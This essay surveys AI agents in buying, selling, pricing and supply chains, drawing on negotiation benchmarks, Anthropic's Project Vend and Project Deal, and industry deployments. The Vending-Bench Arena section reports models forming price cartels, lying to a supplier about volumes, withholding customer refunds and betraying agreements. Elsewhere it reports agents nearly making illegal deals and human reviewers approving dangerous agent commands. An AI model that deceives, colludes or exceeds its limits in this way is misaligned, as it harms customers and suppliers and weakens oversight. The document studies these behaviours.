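Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, kept the instructions the same and varied the model. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses with real retail prices, and only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, with 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, they took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models as the weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing they looked at had made a deal.

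Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than strong buyers, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than strong sellers. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures are for the sale price, and the effect on profit would be larger. Someone who paid 80 for an item and sells it for 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of the price and 70% of the profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses must account for most of the result, and the result may not hold for phones.

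Larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained.

The models in both studies are old, but newer ones also differ. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. The benchmark also scored how much of the available discount each model won, with 0.50 for accepting the supplier's first quote. No model got suppliers down to their lowest price. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.81, and Kimi K2.6 lowest, at 0.60. A company that judged its agent by the number of deals it closed would hardly notice this difference.

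Zhu and colleagues gave each buying agent a budget and told it to reject anything more expensive. GPT-3.5 still went over budget in 6% of cases and the smaller Qwen model in 12%, while the stronger models did so in 3% or less. A limit in the payment system would block these purchases, but it wouldn't stop agents from overpaying within their budget. When their budget was higher than the retail price, several models told the seller what they could spend, and the seller then asked for more than the retail price and got it. Agents with large budgets also generally bargained less hard. A company could therefore set the real cap in the payment system and give its agent a lower figure to aim for.

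### A shop that was too nice to its customers

Real customers can test an agent in ways that researchers don't think of. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop, a fridge with some baskets on top, in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to the customers, who were Anthropic employees, while people from the AI safety company Andon Labs restocked the shop.

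The agent lost money. It gave discount codes to people who persuaded it to, gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent conceded the point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

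The model running the shop followed customers' wishes closely at the expense of the owner's. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it grant requests too readily.

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up, describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. Anthropic also gave the agent an AI manager to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says this was partly because both agents ran on the same model, so the manager had many of the same blind spots.

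People still had to stop some of the deals. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing January's onion price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Another employee stopped the shopkeeper agent from hiring a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper also had to go through a person to buy stock. Intervention worked because the shop was tiny and many of its customers enjoyed watching for mistakes, but most companies' purchasing systems don't operate that way.

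### Selling a bicycle through Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI agents to represent both the buyer and the seller in each sale. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others, and nobody could step in once trading began. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

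Participants were mostly happy. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals close to 4 on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned, because a short interview had not covered that.

Anthropic also ran three additional versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. The agents made 782 deals across all four versions. In two of the three additional versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for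 a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic concludes that people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed versions and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

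This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 28 people took part. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to detect a difference, so the results are compatible both with people noticing nothing and with a modest preference for the better agent. But the participants could compare all four sets of results, whereas a real customer would see only one. For example, the woman whose bicycle sells for $38 would probably never learn that another agent would have got $65.

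In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices it got, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, the instructions made a large difference. The tournament's entrants had days to test and rewrite their instructions, while Anthropic's employees only mentioned a preference in an interview. Most shoppers would behave more like the employees, so their results would depend mainly on which model they could afford.

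The participants in Project Deal were also volunteers trading with their colleagues for small sums. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, and no business's survival depended on the outcome. A gap of two or three dollars on a second-hand item is tolerable, but the same percentage gap on a company's annual purchases could exceed its profit.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

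Agents that each serve their own users well can also together hurt everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Although the instructions did not ask the agents to collude, prices soon rose above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues found that the agents set higher prices partly to avoid a price war.

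To see how this can happen, suppose two agents sell the same bottled drink, which costs each of them $1.50. Each day, 100 customers all buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same. Each agent can see the other's price and tries to maximize its profit over a year.

| | First agent's daily profit | Second agent's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.00 | $25 | $25 |
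| First charges $2.50, second charges $2.00 | $0 | $50 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $50 | $50 |
| First charges $2.40, second charges $2.50 | $90 | $0 |
| Both charge $2.40 | $45 | $45 |

1. Both agents start at $2.00. The first raises its price to $2.50 and loses a day's profit of $25.
2. The second agent can stay at $2.00 and earn $50 a day, but only until the first gives up and comes back down. If it also charges $2.50, both can earn $50 every day, so it follows.
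3. The first agent now considers cutting its price to $2.40. It would win every customer for a day and earn $40 extra.
4. The second agent would match the cut the next day, and both would then earn $45 instead of $50. The $40 gain would be gone after eight more days, and for the rest of the year the first agent would be worse off.
5. Neither agent cuts its price, and customers keep paying $2.50.

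The agents have not exchanged any messages, so an investigator would have no agreement to find. To keep prices high, each agent only has to predict that its rival will match a price cut. That prediction could come from past prices or from text about price wars in a language model's training data.

High prices are easier to maintain when agents respond quickly to each other's price changes. If the second agent changed its prices only once a week, the first could earn an extra $280 before the second responded, and that gain would take 56 days to disappear. High prices are harder to maintain when there are many sellers, prices are hidden or new competitors enter. Pricing software at petrol stations raises the same question of whether automated sellers can keep prices high, but with real customers.

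Neither owner would see anything wrong, because profits have doubled and every pricing decision makes sense by itself. An owner who objected could order its agent to charge $2.00, which would benefit customers, but the owner would lose money once its rival matched the price. The customers have a reason to complain, but neither agent works for them.

### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can write to each other can simply agree on a price. Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. The company has repeated the simulation with successive generations of models, so its results are more current than those of most of these experiments.

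Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in early 2026 and organised a price cartel, Inc. reported. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount from one supplier after falsely telling them that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It also refused to pay refunds to customers and counted the unpaid refunds among its successes for the year.

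Less than a year earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been giving away crisps in Anthropic's office. It failed by neglecting its owner's interests, whereas the model in the later test neglected everyone else's. The later test had no real customers and scored the models only on their final bank balance. That score is close to the incomplete objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, since it leaves out things such as honesty and fair prices.

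Later models show no steady trend in deception or cartel-forming. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception had returned. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor buy stock from Fable 5's business, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain."

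The July 2026 game used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

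Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine without competitors.) Customers are better off when a cartel breaks down, but one game is too little evidence that betrayal is profitable for the agent, given how much results varied between runs of the Beer Game.

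These simulations show that models will fix prices when their only goal is money and nobody punishes them. They don't show how often a company's agents would fix prices, since a real company could forbid it, read their emails and face fines. The simulations also cover only a year, whereas a business that deceives its suppliers and customers has to keep dealing with them for many years.

If cheating is more profitable, companies that choose agents by their profits in a trial will tend to choose ones that collude, even if no manager asks for a cartel. The evidence on whether honest agents earn less is mixed. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and also made less money. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with what Sam Altman called clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman runs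 the company that makes GPT-5.5, so he is not a neutral judge, but his example suggests that a model can win without cheating.

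## Records and surveys: what companies have already handed over

Amazon and Alibaba have handed over much of their routine forecasting and ordering to software, even though they have more to lose from its mistakes than researchers who run the Beer Game. The software mainly uses kinds of machine learning and mathematical optimisation that predate chatbots. Agents built on language models are newer to this work and so far mostly recommend actions or settle small deals.

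### Forecasting sales

In 2012, Amazon's senior managers began asking whether its buyers, known as vendor managers, needed to forecast sales themselves, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 popular ones but failed on those that sold only occasionally. Amazon's scientists tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what the buyers had done.

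The forecasts first appeared on buyers' screens as advice. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and managers soon set high targets for the share of decisions staff should leave entirely to the software.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, now says the forecasting models process over 400 million items. It also claims that Amazon's forecasting and distribution software saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but this is the company's own estimate, on a page promoting its services. Amazon's supply chain director told Inside Retail (2025) that the current model is transformer-based. Language models have the same basic design, though this one predicts sales instead of text.

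The forecasts have sometimes failed because of simple data errors. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* reports that Ralf Herbrich, who led the work, ordered a review after seeing a bad forecast for white socks. Amazon had 58,000 colour categories because misspellings and unusual spellings counted as separate colours. Herbrich could catch the mistake because everyone knows that white socks sell steadily. A similar mistake in the forecast for an obscure machine part could go unnoticed for much longer.

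### Placing orders

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of automated ordering at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. On its Tmall site, Alibaba sells more than 100,000 products from its own stock, which it holds separately in about 20 main warehouses. By October 2025, a neural network was setting the order quantities for all of these products, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba trains the network, which is not a language model, by reinforcement learning. The network makes ordering decisions against past sales records and gradually shifts towards those with better results.

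A network that can choose any quantity may learn absurd habits, so Xie and colleagues give it a rule from inventory textbooks:

order = target − (stock in the warehouse + stock on its way), or zero if the result is negative.

The network sets the target by weighting short-term and long-term past sales, short-term and long-term forecasts, and a constant. If the target is 500 units, the warehouse holds 200 and 180 are on their way, the order is 120. The formula always subtracts stock on its way, which the language models in the Beer Game tended to leave out. But this subtraction is not a safeguard, because the network could in principle learn to cancel it out.

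Alibaba's staff still decide how to balance empty shelves against money tied up in goods. They set goals for how often products sell out and how long stock sits in the warehouse, and the system turns those goals into weights for training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the weights make a one-point cut in the stockout rate count about as much as holding stock for two fewer days. Shoppers influence the result only through their purchases. Nobody records what they would have bought after a product sold out, so Alibaba estimates those missing sales from the time of day when the stock ran out.

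Xie and colleagues report several comparisons:

| Period | Products | Compared with | Time in stock | Stockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products, picked because they had problems | The other 90%, before and after the change | 9.53 days shorter | 0.83% lower |
| April 2025 | All imported products | A simulation of the old software | 1 day shorter | No clear change |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old software | 2 days shorter | No clear change |
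| July–August 2025 | Imported products | The same months of 2024 | 20% shorter | Not noticeably worse |

The first result probably exaggerates the benefit, since products picked for doing badly often improve anyway. The last could reflect other changes between the two years. The April figures are more believable, though they depend on the simulation being accurate. Alibaba estimates that it needed 350 million yuan less stock, out of 5 billion, which saves it about 13 million yuan (less than $2 million) a year in financing costs, a very small sum for a company of its size.

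All these comparisons are between new and older software, so they don't show how much better the network is than a human buyer. If Alibaba abandoned the network, it would presumably go back to its earlier programs, so its fallback also depends on software. Buyers may still change some orders even with full coverage, and Xie and colleagues keep many details of the deployment confidential.

JD.com's results look better but cover much less. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, tested a model on 331 snack products in September 2025. The model first learned to imitate orders that an optimisation program had worked out from past sales. Reinforcement learning then refined it, and experts could guide it for special events such as promotions. Compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, it cut the time products spent in stock by 5.27 days and holding costs by about 30%, and raised the in-stock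 rate by 2.29%. The test covered only one month of sales of cakes, meat snacks and egg snacks, so it is little evidence of how the model would handle furniture or a bad winter.

*JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a separate JD.com system that lets analysts trace a strange stock level back to the sales forecast behind it. This helps people decide when to intervene, because someone who sees only an order for 9,000 umbrellas cannot tell whether the software has made a mistake or is responding to a coming storm.

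At Amazon, automation made it harder for buyers to intervene. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reports that buyers could at first easily override the software, for example by ordering more when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign, which was information the algorithm lacked. Later, anyone who overrode it had to justify the decision. Kantrowitz adds that some changes needed approval from a category manager, who was much more senior. Both accounts rely largely on former employees and describe Amazon before 2020. By 2022, one Amazon data scientist's work included looking for anomalies in the automated buying system, according to a speaker's biography from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. This is also a form of oversight, but it assumes that most orders need no attention.

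Amazon still decides by algorithm when, where and how much to order, according to *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration*, a 2026 Amazon Science article. Suppliers then decide how much of each order to fill.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study mostly by Amazon researchers, gives an idea of what such software optimises. It found that a learned ordering policy beat traditional methods in a trial at "a large e-retailer". The policy's reward is the price of what it sells minus the cost of what it buys, and doesn't depend on how badly a customer needs an item. Missing the sale of a cheap bandage therefore lowers the reward less than missing the sale of an expensive toy.

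### Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and could not afford enough buyers to negotiate with all of them. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of its suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. Walmart had a chatbot from the software company Pactum negotiate with some of these suppliers. Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the negotiation scenarios, which became structured scripts, so the chatbot had much less freedom than a modern language-model agent.

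Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to the pilot, which took place before the end of 2022, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

These suppliers had chosen to take part, and Walmart did not compare the chatbot with human buyers negotiating similar deals. The results also measure success from Walmart's side. When Walmart pays later, suppliers wait longer for their money, and small ones may have to borrow in the meantime. The chatbot could offer something in return, such as a chance to sell more products, so both sides may have gained, but the savings figure alone is not enough to establish that.

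Walmart has since gone further and uses AI to agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). In July, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart's use of Pactum for payment terms and discounts as "at scale". According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, customers set the rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside those limits goes to their staff. Even a very favourable interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine says that major contracts and strategic suppliers need human judgement.

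News reports often fail to distinguish between negotiating a deal and deciding to accept it. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as companies that run AI negotiators at scale. Revilla and Saenz, who have studied such systems for more than six years, describe only Walmart's as fully autonomous and class the other two as semi-autonomous. At Maersk, the AI negotiates prices and learns from earlier rounds with the same supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement.

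In an Amazon pilot, one optimisation program represented Amazon and another represented a large maker of consumer goods. A coordinating program proposed a delivery plan and prices, each side's program returned the best plan for its company at those prices, and the coordinator adjusted its proposal until the two plans agreed. Neither company had to reveal its costs. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) provides the theory.

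Suppose Amazon wants a shipment delivered to an eastern warehouse, which would cost Amazon 100 and the supplier 80. Sending it west would cost Amazon 110 and the supplier 50.

1. The total cost falls from 180 to 160, so the programs choose the western warehouse.
2. The supplier pays Amazon 10, the extra cost that the change causes Amazon.
3. Amazon ends up with the same cost as before. The supplier pays 60 in all instead of 80, before any separate fee for taking part.

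The supplier has no reason to lie about its costs, because the payment depends only on Amazon's costs. If it overstated a saving of 5 to win the western delivery, it would pay 10 to save 5.

This supports the economists who think separate firms can coordinate without merging. But the bargaining starts from Amazon's preferred plan, and payments go only from the supplier to Amazon. A company with less power over its suppliers might have to start from a different plan. Amazon reports that the nine-week pilot cut costs but does not say by how much.

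### Routing shipments and working in warehouses

Microsoft both sells language-model agents and uses them in its own supply chain. Its CargoPilot agent compares routes and types of transport by cost, speed and carbon emissions, then recommends a shipment plan. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*, from March 2026, describes a move towards "fully autonomous agents", but CargoPilot as described there only gives advice.

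Microsoft reported more than 25 agents and applications in that article and aimed for over 100 by the end of 2026. A month later, *AI-Driven Supply Chain*, a set of slides by Microsoft director Bitiukov (2026), put the number at more than 70. The two figures may cover different things. Bitiukov's list includes tools that search for products, compare parts lists and explain forecasts, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how many decisions Microsoft has delegated.

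The reported savings are modest too. Microsoft's logistics teams save "hundreds of hours each month", roughly the work of one to six full-time employees. Microsoft's *AI solution overviews* describes another agent that handles price quotes for more than 30,000 hardware parts and has saved 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure whether shipments or prices improved.

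Other accounts of automated routing are more dramatic but less well documented. A consultant told Talk Business & Politics' *The Supply Side* (2026) that Walmart has spoken publicly about using AI to reroute goods around port disruptions in real time. She warned that suppliers who were still updating spreadsheets would find the system "rerouting around them". If she is right, suppliers may adopt such tools mainly to keep Walmart's business. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a ship that detects danger in the Red Sea, turns south around Africa and renegotiates its delivery dates without a human, but its summary names no ship or company.

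Josh Medow, the head of Mercury, which ships medical samples, is more cautious. He told TechTarget that he does not expect to let AI handle even a delayed flight from Boston to London in the near future. That would mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options, updating the customs broker and telling the recipient. Mercury's first chatbot, which only answered staff questions, failed because it drew on outdated files. It became reliable after the company cut it off from most of its data and rebuilt it on verified documents.

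In warehouses, people often carry out what the software decides. DHL uses smart glasses to guide more than 1,500 workers at 25 American sites as they pick goods, according to Microsoft. Talking Logistics' *When AI Agents Run the Supply Chain* quotes an investor who visited a highly automated Amazon centre in Denver and wrote that its workers "exercise zero judgment". This is one visitor's impression, not a measurement. He also described a fence around the robots' work area, which only specially trained employees may enter when something breaks. Few of the building's many workers could therefore go in and fetch the goods if the robots stopped.

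### Pricing petrol in Germany

Amazon also extended Hands off the Wheel to pricing, but the best evidence on how pricing software affects customers comes from German petrol stations. The stations must report price changes to a public authority, which gives economists a nearly complete record. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* later published in revised form.

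The records do not show which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it. They looked for abrupt, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many stations changed in this way around mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

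A station might buy the software because its local market is already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption across each station's whole brand, because a decision at headquarters affects whether a station gets the software but has little to do with local conditions.

Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had local competitors. Stations without competitors saw no such rise. The clearest results come from areas with exactly two stations:

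| Stations using the software | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One of the two | None |
| Both | About 28% higher |

Margins rose only when both competitors used the software. If it only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations that had no rival or whose rival still set prices by hand. Margins also took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning that price cuts would not be profitable, much as the language models did in Fish and colleagues' simulated market. But Assad and colleagues could see only prices, not the software's reasoning, so they cannot tell whether the programs learned this from each other or came with settings that discouraged price wars.

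For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is just over 2 cents, which few drivers would notice. Each owner could still switch the software off but, like the two drink sellers, had no reason to. For drivers, who still wanted cheap petrol, this is a failure of direction. No single company would discover it by checking its own system, and Assad and colleagues found it only by comparing thousands of stations.

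### What surveys and forecasts count

Surveys cover far more companies than these cases, but their questions are usually too broad to show who makes the decisions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the flat profit figure is more believable than the rise in use. The 40% can also include companies whose agents answer employees' IT questions while people place every order.

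The US Census Bureau, which has nothing to sell, asks businesses of all sizes whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). This is consistent with McKinsey's higher number, because most American businesses are small. A café owner who asks a chatbot to write a menu would count as a user, even though she has not delegated any purchasing.

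Forecasts are even vaguer. PYMNTS repeats a projection that 45% of "G2000" companies, the 2,000 largest in the world, will adopt "agentic AI-driven supply chain orchestration" by 2029, but doesn't name the source. It is probably the market research firm IDC, which words its annual predictions this way. The number would still be an analyst's guess, not a count of companies' plans. It is also hard to test because "orchestration" could mean anything from a shared dashboard to a system that reroutes ships. Revilla and Saenz cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, which would include companies that only use it to draft emails to suppliers.

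David Vallejo, who runs SAP's digital supply chain business, told TechTarget that companies let software make many low-impact decisions "lights out," or without human involvement, but still want a person involved when a decision affects several companies or a promise to a customer. He thinks the technology is ahead of customers' trust in it. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, another supply chain software company, is less confident in the technology. He says that software can reliably plan how to load and route trucks, but that agents struggle when conditions differ from what they were programmed for.

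Vallejo also says that people now approve decisions more than they work on them. After a month at industry events, Adrian Gonzalez of Talking Logistics wrote in October 2025 that in many cases all the human does is press "Okay". Company reports that people approve every deal may therefore exaggerate human control, just as reports of agents "at scale" may exaggerate how much companies have delegated. To judge how much control people have, one would need to know how often they reject decisions and whether they are right to do so.

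## Field studies: what happens when people review or overrule automated decisions

Reviewers can stop a bad order only if they have time to notice it. Suppose a retailer's AI agents produce 50,000 order lines a day, each for one product going to one warehouse, and ten people spend seven hours reviewing them. That leaves about 5 seconds per line, enough to read the product's name and the quantity but not to look up last year's sales or call the supplier. If each line took five minutes, the retailer would need about 595 reviewers.

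Most companies would therefore have software pick out the suspicious order lines. If it flags 1% of the day's lines, the ten reviewers have 500 cases and about 8 minutes for each, but they now control only what the software flags. Suppose that 200 of the day's lines are bad and the software flags 80% of them. The reviewers get 160 bad lines mixed in with 340 good ones, and the other 40 bad lines go out unreviewed, however good the reviewers are. If the reviewers also recognise only half of the bad lines they see, 120 bad lines go out in total.

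### When people know something the software doesn't

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) tested how profits changed when merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. The overrides made the tool's decisions less profitable, by 5.77% in the paper's published version. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages may well have more information about it than the software has. For an old part, the sales records probably contain most of the information a merchant would need.

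*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. In three of them, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a reason, such as a promotion, but one who raises it by 3% may only be reacting to last week's sales. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

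These planners were correcting fairly crude software. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, explains that such companies most commonly started from a simple statistical method that used only a product's own past sales. Planners would have less to add to a modern system that already accounts for promotions.

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack the items. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the worker knew more than the algorithm and had a better solution. A packer can see, for example, that a soft jacket will squash. In other cases the instructions were too complicated to follow, so the worker took a bigger box. Overall, the departures made packing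 slower.

Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm to account for these departures instead of forbidding them, then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the packages they targeted, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. Overrides can therefore show a company where its instructions don't suit the people who carry them out, even when most of them are mistakes.

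Overrides do harm when people redo a calculation that the software does better. In another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. Judging when stock will run out is mostly arithmetic, and managers rarely have relevant information that the system lacks.

### Taking away the power to override at Zalando

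Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, went further and blocked its managers' decisions. Its software sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow a narrow part of the fashion market, can propose a deeper discount, which then applies in every country. Pricing managers approve these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, so two people can approve a price that the second has never looked at.

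*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando ignored some of the discounts its category managers proposed and kept the software's prices. In the first experiment, the managers did not know about this. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The results in the table are for products that managers wanted to discount.

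| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts blocked | Only from the half that software predicted would do worst | All, whatever their predicted quality |
| Size | 12 countries, 15 days | 8 countries, 13 days |
| Price | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No clear change |

The 237% is less impressive than it looks. The discounted products earned little to begin with, and some groups of them lost money, so even a modest gain was a large percentage increase. The experiment also ended while the unsold clothes were still in the warehouse, and Zalando might have had to discount them heavily later, which would have reduced the profit.

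In the second experiment, Huelden and colleagues also compared discounts by predicted quality. Blocking the half predicted to be better reduced profit, so the managers must have known something useful about those products. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but the result was not statistically significant. They conclude that companies should use software to tell good overrides from bad ones and block only the bad ones.

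Letting software decide when managers may override the pricing algorithm would probably work in an ordinary week. Zalando's prediction compares the profit margin expected at the manager's price with the margin expected at the algorithm's price. But if the company's estimates for a product are badly wrong, perhaps because a trend has just started, the prediction may be wrong too. The manager would then lose the power to override when it is most useful.

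Profit is also only one measure of a good override. Managers at Zalando could only lower prices, so blocking their overrides meant that shoppers paid more. If a coffee buyer overrode an agent to keep buying from small cooperatives, the override would count as a failure in a study of profits, even if the company had promised its customers that it would support those cooperatives.

### Approving without checking

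Many reviewers never override anything. The best records of how people approve an AI agent's actions come from programming, where people use agents most. Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

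Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Adding the testers to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

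Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them. People protecting their own work might be more careful, but even if they were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

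Users also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble.

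That is plausible, but people mostly interrupted to get the work done. They most often did so to supply missing information or a correction, or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and a buyer with thousands of orders a day cannot watch each one.

The study also covers other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these agents' actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, even though complex work is harder to follow. Claude made these classifications and could not see whether someone checked the results later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and at most a few percent were in e-commerce, so these figures provide little direct evidence about purchasing.

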